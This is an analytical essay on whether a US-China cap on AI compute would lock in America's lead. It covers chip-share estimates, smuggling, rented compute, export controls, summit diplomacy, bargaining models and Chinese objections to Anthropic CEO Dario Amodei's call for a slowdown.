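# Why a compute cap set during a US lead looks like permanent inferiority to China

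## Compute caps and the size of the American lead

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computing power, or "compute", that may be used to build or run advanced artificial intelligence. Most of this power comes from specialised chips that operators install by the tens of thousands in data centres. The argument is mostly about a cap between the United States and China, which lead the world in AI by a wide margin. The United States has between five and seven times as much AI compute as China, depending on how one counts, so a limit signed today would bind two parties of very different strength. Anyone who proposes such a limit has to explain why China would accept it, since Beijing has good reason to suspect that it would turn a temporary American lead into a lasting one.

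### What a cap would limit

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP per second measures a machine's speed, and total FLOP measures the size of a training run, in which a model learns from data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak speed of the leading system in March 2025, the Colossus data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At that speed, it would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Real training runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

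A treaty could limit either training runs or installed compute. A training-run cap limits the FLOP used to train any one model, but not how many models a country trains at once. A cap on installed compute limits either the total stock of AI chips a country or company operates or only how fast that stock grows. Because chips differ in speed, analysts usually measure installed compute in H100-equivalents, multiples of Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second.

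Compute attracts this attention partly because it matters and partly because it is hard to hide. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the compute behind notable AI models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, and they describe that growth as a major driver of the models' capabilities. Data and algorithms, the other main inputs, fit on a hard drive, but compute requires hardware that an inspector can count. Colossus held 200,000 chips, had hardware worth about $7 billion and drew 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. Chip production is also highly concentrated. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

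Compute, however, is only a proxy for what a model can do. The same Stanford report describes OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than xAI's Grok 4 but matches it on several benchmarks because its developers selected the training data more carefully. A cap set in FLOP would allow increasingly capable models as methods improve, unless the parties kept lowering it.

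Supporters of a cap mostly fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in every field, and especially a rush among rivals to build it. A developer that slows down to make its systems safe may lose to one that does not, and governments face the same problem with each other. A limit that binds everyone would let them be cautious without losing to rivals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has warned of the danger for two decades, wants governments to set such limits by international agreement. The worry has also reached industry and Congress. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November 2026 about the risk of losing control over superintelligence, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, reposted it with a call to pause advanced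 AI development and ban superintelligence. In VOA's account, she gave no figure for compute. But governments would need some way to verify a pause, and the obvious way is to monitor chips.

### Counting the chips

The best-known estimate of the gap comes from the supercomputer study by Pilz and colleagues. They collected public records of some 500 AI supercomputers that, when they opened, each had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system, and found about 75% of the total performance in the United States and 15% in China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) gives the same American share for 2025 and puts the European Union below 5%.

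The study covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Its estimates of each country's share are accurate if the missing systems are distributed across countries like the known ones, which Pilz and colleagues think is broadly the case. That assumption looks weakest for China, because so little about its data centres is public. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses the same kind of data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. The study also counts machines by location, though customers can rent them from other countries.

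In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a newer estimate that tracks chips instead of buildings, using customs records and figures for domestic production. The estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investors' newsletter from Banyan Hill, breaks the same data down by year. The American share of new compute was 60–63% from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were weaker, so a count that isn't adjusted for speed makes the gap look about half as wide as it is.

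Customs records can miss smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap Epoch AI considers consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Its broader estimate is that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total compute. The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, so the median is highly uncertain. The estimate covers chips physically brought into China and excludes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

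Rented compute may matter more to the models at the frontier. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that data centres abroad supplied about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. They supplied a third of the compute good enough to train the most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk had put the overall share at more than a third in April, but revised it after building a new estimation model. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected the share to be a quarter by the end of 2026. There is also some evidence from the models. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. American rules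 bar these chips from China, so the companies could only have rented them or bought them from smugglers.

Data on who owns AI compute do not show who uses it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but it cautions that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. A Chinese developer, for example, can train a model on an American-owned cluster in Southeast Asia.

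Estimates of China's total stock give a rough check on the shares. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two. The first adds up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and access to Western cloud services to get about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The second works from what Chinese AI companies appear to be doing and gets 2.8 million, but its writer admits to a lot of "vibes-based guessing", so the close match is weaker confirmation than it looks. Stanford puts the world total at 17.1 million. That would give China about 16%, including chips located in other countries, though the Chinese and world totals may not refer to quite the same date.

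The estimates for China range from about 10% to about 16%, and much of the spread comes from whether the analyst counts rented machines. All of them put China well behind the United States. Even if Epoch had missed half of China's chips, the United States would still have more than three times as many H100-equivalents.

The difference in production is wider still. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites figures from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, that partly explain the gap. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as powerful as the H100, which Nvidia launched four years ago. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processor dies, gets an estimated 26% of usable chips from its 7-nanometre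 process, against 90% at TSMC. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, is even scarcer and limits Huawei's output. Huawei's own AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, reflects these constraints, with about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing Huawei with Nvidia leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and electricity, which China is adding far faster than the United States. Forecasters disagree about whether power or chips will decide the race.

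### The lag in models

The American lead of seven to one in chips has not produced a comparable lead in models. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States is about 6.5 months ahead in overall capability. The institute reasons that the United States has roughly 16 times as much compute for training, which by itself would imply a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese developers close around half of that gap through distillation. They train a model on a stronger model's answers, which gives it some of the same abilities without their having to pay for the original training run. The accusation that Chinese companies do this against the wishes of American ones is contentious, and China's embassy called the claims about one of them, Moonshot, entirely unfounded.

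Other measures give different gaps. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 1,503 points to 1,464 on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. A 39-point lead means that voters prefer the leading model about 56 times in 100, which is barely noticeable in ordinary use. But a joint American and British assessment found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the latest American models at cyber operations. The Arena figure probably understates the gap that matters for a cap, because the dangers that motivate a cap come from skills like hacking, where casual voters would never see the difference.

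China's lag in months also depends on its access to American technology. If distillation and rented chips account for as much of China's position as these estimates suggest, Washington could widen the gap by cutting off both, which it has begun trying to do.

### Export controls at the end of 2026

Export controls are American and allied rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. The United States introduced its controls on advanced chips in October 2022, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them. The controls have both tightened and loosened over the past year.

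In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell. A January 2026 rule put this into effect by letting officials license exports case by case, for chips up to the performance of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow up to a million chips to be exported. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but computes at the same speed, so a million of them would have raised ChinaTalk's total for China by more than a third.

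Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview on 20 November that China had ordered few H200s because it wanted to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He confirmed that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence. Chinese regulators have also told new data-centre projects with state funding to use only domestic AI chips, according to a Reuters report that Heffernan cites. Part of the present gap is thus Beijing's own choice, made to reduce its later dependence on American suppliers. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump has suggested Blackwell sales might follow in two or three years, once those chips are no longer the most advanced.

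On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to rented compute. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the new rule as a restriction on exports to overseas data centres that let Chinese companies train their models on advanced chips. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply any data centre abroad that will give companies with Chinese parents access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips. The requirement also applies to access by companies from other countries on the American restricted list, including Russia and Iran. Operators that already serve such customers have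 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social networks run, as well as American companies that report their shipments. It formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of Biden-era chip export controls that the government never enforced.

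It is uncertain how much this rule will restrict Chinese companies. ChinaTalk calls it a landmark but points out that it does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. It is also unclear whether the government is willing to enforce the rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, but enforcement falls to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, is accused of stalling a crackdown on chip diversion. The current figures for rented compute predate any effect of the rule.

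### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official talks on AI have advanced alongside the controls, but not very far. Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned session as the first of its kind under the Trump administration.

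Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that at the second summit, in Washington in September, the White House announced that the dialogue on AI's risks and benefits would be called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and would next meet by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The two sides also agreed on a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents, but Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each government would have to tell the other.

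The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the rule on rented compute. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes the Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes a general promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, and does not mention a session of the new dialogue. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the chip rule. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as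 trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December and that their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

None of these accounts mentions negotiations over a limit on compute. Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

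## When a cap locks in a lead and when it does not

Whether a cap would make the American lead permanent depends on what it limits and on what would have happened without it. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, with 75 in the United States, 15 in China and 10 everywhere else, roughly the shares that Pilz and colleagues found for early 2025. China's true share could be a few points higher or lower, but the arithmetic works the same way.

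### Three ways to write the limit

The simplest cap is a freeze on installed compute. Neither country may add to its stock, so the United States stays at 75 units and China at 15, a ratio of five to one, for as long as the freeze lasts. Chinese companies could raise any amount of money and build any number of power stations without changing that ratio, so the charge of permanent inferiority is true of this design while the freeze is in force.

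A cap on growth looks gentler, but it still lets the absolute gap widen. If both countries may double their stock every two years, after four years the United States has 300 units and China has 60. The ratio is still five to one, but the gap has grown from 60 units to 240. The ratio probably matters more in a direct contest, such as one between hackers and defenders. The absolute numbers matter for a project that needs, say, 100 units running at once, which only the United States could now attempt.

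A growth cap written in units instead of percentages shrinks the United States' relative lead. If each country may add 15 units a year, the United States has 135 after four years and China has 75. The gap is still 60 units, but the ratio has fallen to 1.8 to one. This requires China to actually get 15 units a year, which would mean doubling its stock in the first year, and American export controls aim to prevent that.

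A cap could instead limit only the size of each training run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes such a cap, set at the same level for every country. Suppose the largest permitted run takes 5 units of compute for three months. Both countries have enough compute for that, so the largest new Chinese model can be as big as the largest new American one. But the United States could train fifteen such models at once, and China only three.

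In practice, most of the surplus would go to other work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival countries, divides a laboratory's compute among serving customers, research to make models stronger, and safety research. A ceiling on training runs leaves the United States with five times as much compute as China for all three. Five times the chips can serve roughly five times as many users, but they probably don't produce five times the research, because researchers try their most promising experiments first. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress, so a fivefold advantage makes American research about 2.2 times as fast as China's. The assumption is illustrative, not measured, but even a much smaller advantage in speed would add up over a decade.

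The surplus could also be used for breakout, which means leaving the agreement and racing to a forbidden capability with the resources already in hand. Suppose the forbidden model needs twenty times as much training as the ceiling allows. Using all 75 of its units, the United States would finish in four months, while China, with 15, would need twenty. No government would put every chip into one run, but if both used half their chips, China would still take five times as long. So a ceiling that sets the same limit for both countries could leave China much more exposed if the agreement collapsed.

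The danger also grows over time if the ceiling doesn't stop installed compute from increasing. In Gan's model, the two countries stop improving their models with the follower six months behind, while the compute of both keeps doubling every six months. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years of compliance it would need only 5.74 months, so the leader would have less than half as long to notice and respond. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, the 12 months on the first day would fall to 4.4. Gan took the lag and the 12 months from a scenario, so the exact figures mean little, but the direction of the effect makes it hard to reassure both sides, because the additional Chinese compute that protects China from an American breakout also makes the United States less safe from a Chinese one.

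### What a cap does not freeze

American companies would still have the models they had trained before the cap. If the cap is higher than the compute used to train the best American model, China can train an equivalent and catch up. If the cap is lower, the United States keeps a model that China may never match by training with as much compute, unless the agreement also stops American companies from using it.

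How quickly China could catch up depends partly on how much it learns from American work. In Gan's model, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the spread of the leader's methods, which closes about a tenth of the gap each month. As the gap shrinks, there is less to learn, so the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. The 81% follows from Gan's assumptions about the lag and catch-up time, not from a measurement of Chinese copying. Under these assumptions, a ceiling that held the leader at its current level but let the follower train up to that level would erase the lead in models in about a year, while a pause that stopped both countries would preserve it.

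Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in leading AI supercomputers and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. A treaty that counted chips would therefore stop only one of these two sources of growth, and it would favour the country with the better chipmakers. If chip numbers were frozen while American chips became four times as fast and Chinese chips twice as fast, the American 75 units would become 300 and the Chinese 15 would become 30, raising the ratio from five to one to ten to one. Counting in H100-equivalents avoids this, but inspectors then have to establish the speed of each chip as well as the number of chips.

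Chips also wear out, so a freeze needs a rule for replacing them. Suppose a fifth of the original stock fails each year. The United States then needs 15 new units a year to maintain its stock, and China needs 3. If export controls remained in force and Chinese factories could supply only 1 unit a year, China's stock would fall to 9 units in three years. The ratio would rise above eight to one even if both countries obeyed the freeze. If the treaty banned replacement altogether, both stocks would shrink in proportion and the ratio would stay at five to one. The right to replace chips would therefore do little for China unless it could also make or buy them.

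Knowledge of how to train models is the hardest thing to freeze. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for three years under a fixed ceiling, developers could train models that would have needed about 27 times as much compute when the ceiling took effect. Both countries could benefit if both had access to the new methods. But researchers need compute to discover and test those methods. If they need a lot of it, the country with five times the chips would make most of the discoveries, and even an equal training ceiling would preserve its lead.

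### How much compute new methods need

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested this on past discoveries. He listed 36 innovations used to pre-train Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Where the paper that introduced an innovation gave enough information, he added up the FLOP used in its experiments and worked out the speed of the hardware.

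Many of the totals are tiny by current standards. The experiments behind the transformer, the architecture of nearly all modern language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no FLOP, mostly because they were more efficient ways to do the same calculation and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for short tests, in one case the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

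Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. A cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. Both are far tighter than a cap that would restrict a whole country to 15 units. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. His employer wants governments to cap compute, so he had no obvious reason to look for this result.

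This is good news for China, but it depends rather heavily on older discoveries. The FLOP used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and none of the eight innovations from 2024 in Barnett's list fits under the GPT-2 limit. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. China's estimated 2.7 million H100-equivalents would still be enough for 2,700 such projects at once if nobody needed the chips for anything else. American researchers' advantage would then be that they could try more ideas, but no class of discovery would be out of China's reach.

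The study has errors in both directions. It counts published experiments but misses failed attempts and later large-scale tests. It also omits the leading American laboratories' closed models and everything developers do after pre-training, including the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models. But people with less compute would presumably use it more carefully, so some of the discoveries above a limit might have been possible below it. For lock-in, the missing failures seem the most serious gap, because a country with five times the compute can make far more attempts that might fail, and some of the extra ones will succeed.

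### What China would have without a deal

A cap makes China worse off only if its share of compute under the cap is smaller than the share it expects without a deal. A cap that preserves a five-to-one US lead is worse for China than parity, but China wouldn't be giving up parity by signing.

Suppose the Chinese government expects to have 40% of the world's compute in ten years, because its chip factories will improve and it will add power stations faster than the United States. If other countries still have 10%, the American share falls to 50% and the ratio of American to Chinese compute drops from 5:1 to 1.25:1. A ten-year freeze at 15% would then leave China 25 percentage points below the share it expected. If China's share were going to rise steadily by 2.5 points a year, a two-year freeze would leave it only 5 points behind, and if growth then resumed at the same rate, it would reach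 40% in year twelve instead of year ten. A freeze with no end date is the worst case for China, because its share would never start rising again.

A freeze is attractive to whichever side expects to lose ground. Suppose the Chinese government expects its share of compute to fall to 8%, because export controls hold and American companies keep outspending their Chinese rivals. The United States would have 82%, more than ten times as much. The same freeze at 15% would give China nearly twice the share it expects without a deal, and the United States would be the one making the sacrifice.

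Shares leave out the benefits of having more compute. If the world total would have grown tenfold over the decade, to 1,000 units, China's 8% would be 80 units, more than five times what it would have under the freeze. Under the freeze, Chinese hospitals and factories would have less AI to work with, even though China's position relative to the United States would be better. A government that wanted AI mainly for economic growth could reasonably refuse the freeze for that reason. Equal percentage growth would suit it better, because China would have 150 units if both countries were allowed to grow tenfold.

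Nobody in Beijing knows which path is coming. A government that cared only about its expected share, and thought these were the only two possibilities, would refuse a ten-year freeze if it gave the 40% path more than about a 22% chance. The threshold is low because, by signing, China would lose 25 points on the 40% path and gain only 7 on the 8% path. A government that feared falling to 8% more than it valued reaching 40% would need better odds before it refused.

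A cap may also make both countries safer, and China could accept a smaller share for that reason. Gan's model gives a way to compare the two. A country's payoff is its chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe, multiplied by the value of survival plus its share of strategic control, minus its costs. Gan's illustrative numbers put survival at 1 and full control at 4. Catastrophe has a 10% chance if both countries pause and 40% if both race, and the costs are 0.2 for pausing and 0.8 for racing. Gan gives each country half of the control either way. If China instead gets 15% with a deal and 40% without one, its payoffs are

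- with a deal: 0.9 × (1 + 0.15 × 4) − 0.2 = 1.24
- without a deal: 0.6 × (1 + 0.40 × 4) − 0.8 = 0.76

So China should sign, although its share is much smaller. But if Chinese leaders think racing and pausing each carry a 10% chance of catastrophe, the race is worth 1.54 and they should refuse. Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and a share of chips is not the same as a share of control. Still, the exercise shows that a government can believe the 40% forecast and rationally accept 15% if it thinks the race is dangerous enough.

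### Why two optimists may find no terms

Each government will make its own forecast, and the two forecasts may be incompatible. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the standard model of this problem. Two countries have to divide $100. Either can start a fight instead, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain it would win, each values fighting at $80. No split of $100 gives both of them $80, so they fight, even though at least one must be wrong.

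For compute, the alternative to an agreement is a race rather than a war. The United States and China have 90% of the world's compute to divide between them. Suppose each would give up 10 percentage points of its expected share to avoid the expense and danger of racing. The table shows the results for different forecasts of China's share in ten years.

| American forecast of China's share | Chinese forecast of China's share | Most the US would allow China | Least China would accept | Terms both prefer |
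|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 25% | 5% | 5–25% |
| 40% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 30–50% |
| 8% | 40% | 18% | 30% | none |
| 40% | 8% | 50% | 0% | 0–50% |

When the governments agree about the future, there are always terms that both prefer to a race, even if the forecast is bad for one of them. If both expect China to reach 40%, a freeze at 15% would fail, but a cap that lets China rise to 35% would work. If each is optimistic about itself, the United States insists on at least 72 points and China on at least 30, a total of 102 when only 90 are available. A deal would then be possible only if each side valued avoiding the race at 16 points or more. If both are pessimistic, the range of possible deals is very wide.

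Governments often have reasons not to share the information that might solve this. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance. Japan knew more about both armies than Russia did, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained its plan of attack, it would have helped Russia defeat it. China could face a similar problem with its chip industry. If its factories were doing better than Americans think, showing them to American inspectors would strengthen China's position in the negotiations, but it would also show Washington which tools to restrict next.

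Some disagreements would remain even if both sides were completely open. Fearon suspects that the difficulty of forecasting may cause more disagreements than secrecy does. He also knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis decided they were less likely to win because the other side had refused to back down. If the same is true of compute, a Chinese refusal to sign would do little to convince American officials that China was on its way to 40%.

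### Why promises are hard to believe when power is shifting

Even two governments that agree about the future can fail to reach a deal, because the balance of power may change after they sign. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains how. A country that is weak but rising wants to stop its stronger rival from using its advantage while it still has one. Concessions today may not be enough, so the rising country also has to promise future ones. But once it is strong, it can demand better terms, and nothing forces it to keep its promise. The rival expects this, so it uses its advantage before losing it.

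Bargaining breaks down in this way when the shift in power is larger than the surplus that the two sides would save by not fighting. In Powell's simplest case, with two patient countries, the condition is

Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the rising country's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that fighting would destroy. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, a deal fails once the shift exceeds 25 percentage points. The more destructive the fight, the larger the shift that a deal can survive. Neither country has to be greedy or mistaken about the other. Powell shows that the same logic covers coups and civil wars, so it should also apply to a race in which one side can lock in an advantage.

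On the path where China reaches 40%, China is the rising country. It could promise today to stay at 30%, and might mean it. But in year nine it would be strong enough to ask for more, and American officials who expected that might prefer to press their advantage now. If the United States pulls further ahead instead, China becomes the declining country. It would have to rely on American promises to share the benefits of AI or let it catch up later, and it would be in a weak position if the United States changed its mind. In Fearon's account, the declining country acts early more because it fears the peace it will have to accept later than because it expects an attack.

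*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this reasoning to a case where the United States alone acquires AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. Patell and Guest call one difficulty the "power shift problem". A promise made today has to hold when the United States is much less constrained, and penalties that look large now might look trivial to a country made rich by AI. An aggressive government could behave well until it had the technology and then break its word. Leaders also change, so even a rival that trusted the current president would have to guess about the next one. Patell and Guest are less pessimistic about realistic cases, in which nobody is sure that AI will confer such power or that the United States will get there first. A partial assurance may then be enough, and it may only need to last until the rival has caught up.

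Compute makes these promises harder still because it is a source of power. Fearon compares such cases to strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it believed Stalin would use them to press for more. A government that gives up chips, or lets its rival have more of them, similarly weakens its position in the next round of talks. But Powell reports a result of Fearon's that two countries can keep trading territory without fighting as long as each transfer changes the balance only slightly. Powell also finds that a sudden jump has to be fairly large to cause a war. If AI capability rises smoothly with compute, governments could adjust their shares a little at a time. If some amount of compute were enough to automate AI research itself, the last small step to that amount could shift the balance too far for any deal to survive.

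## The Chinese case: a cap would be a trap

A freeze at 75 units to 15 would leave China in the same position whoever proposed it, but Chinese officials and scholars also care who proposes it and what else that country is doing. The United States holds most of the world's AI compute and decides which advanced chips China may buy, and its president and several leading executives say openly that it must stay ahead. When people there suggest that everybody slow down, a Chinese official can reasonably suspect that the slowdown serves the same purpose as the export controls.

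### Containment under another name

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development, which he said would need China's cooperation. In the same essay he urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that the American lead would last. He was writing about the pace of AI development in general, but the replies from China are probably the best public guide to how China would receive a compute cap.

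The state-run Global Times answered the next day with an editorial. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes its claim that Amodei's real aim was to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), the editorial also accused him of wanting to strangle Chinese development first, with bans on chips and machinery and a crackdown on distillation, and to negotiate a slowdown only once the gap had grown.

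If export controls work, every year that Washington waits to agree on a freeze makes the eventual terms worse for China. A freeze today would lock in a US lead of five to one. If the controls held China at 15 units while the United States doubled its stock to 150, a freeze at that point would lock in a lead of ten to one.

Chinese commentators also doubt that the Americans would hold themselves back. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who thinks a leader that finds it harder to stay ahead naturally wants everyone else to slow down, and that no American company will do so itself. In *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points to commercial motives, since Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies whose chips it wants to restrict. Outside China, Lizzi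 Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to frontier compute.

The cap could turn out to be permanent even if American negotiators called it temporary, because nobody seems to know when the United States would feel secure enough to relax it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None had a clear answer, and Amodei's essay calls for a lead "as large as possible".

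China would also depend on its rival for the chips it needed to use its allowance. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes a small version of this problem. The January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 gives the American government a share of the revenue and requires the chips to pass through the United States for testing. According to the paper, this raised fears of tampering and hidden backdoors, and Beijing could see accepting the terms as recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain. The paper concludes that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access. Under a freeze, a Chinese company replacing worn-out Nvidia chips would face the same conditions, and Washington could change them at any time.

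The history of hardware-based AI governance also makes a cap harder for China to trust. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay by a critic of the export controls, traces the idea to safety researchers who were worried about misuse in general. The essay argues that the focus narrowed to China over 2021 and 2022, and that the export controls followed. It presents one side of a dispute, and the controls had other origins too. Still, someone in Beijing who is told that compute limits are about safety has already seen one set of them applied mainly to China.

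Some of this suspicion misreads the Americans. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, argues that analysts in Beijing look for a coordinated plot and a financial motive, so they miss how sincerely people like Amodei believe that AI is dangerous and that democracy is superior. Zhang gives the example of a Chinese acquaintance who works around AI and could hardly believe that Amodei's reasoning was so simple. But sincerity answers only part of the objection, because an honest proposal can still leave China with a fifth of America's compute.

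The Chinese argument is also in some tension with the claim by Qi's experts that the Americans are panicking because Chinese models have nearly caught up. If Chinese developers can do that with a fifth of the compute, a fixed ratio of chips wouldn't necessarily keep their models behind. The experts could reply that these developers have relied on rented chips and on learning from American models, and that a treaty might end both.

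The objection also goes too far if it rules out every limit that a leader proposes. The leader usually sees dangerous behaviour in its models first, so it is likely to be the first to ask for a limit, even one that would be good for everyone. When the United States proposes a cap, China has reason to read the terms closely, especially what the United States would give up. Amodei offers China very little in return in his essay, since he asks for the chip restrictions to continue.

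### What Beijing has said and what others say for it

The Chinese government has been much vaguer than the Global Times. On 14 September, when a reporter asked about Amodei's essay, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and that all parties should work together, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The same newspaper reports that a top Chinese security official wrote an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. Neither official said whether China would accept a limit on compute.

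Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof of American "technological hegemony". But the Associated Press story on ABC News links the ministry's complaint about an American monopoly to a separate dispute over distillation, so the ministry may not have been responding to the slowdown proposal.

Xi Jinping gave the most authoritative statement of the general position in his July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He warned against a "new historical injustice", though he was talking about the gap between rich and developing countries. He also called for early-warning systems and measures to prevent a loss of control over AI, but didn't mention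 a cap, a pause or a ratio.

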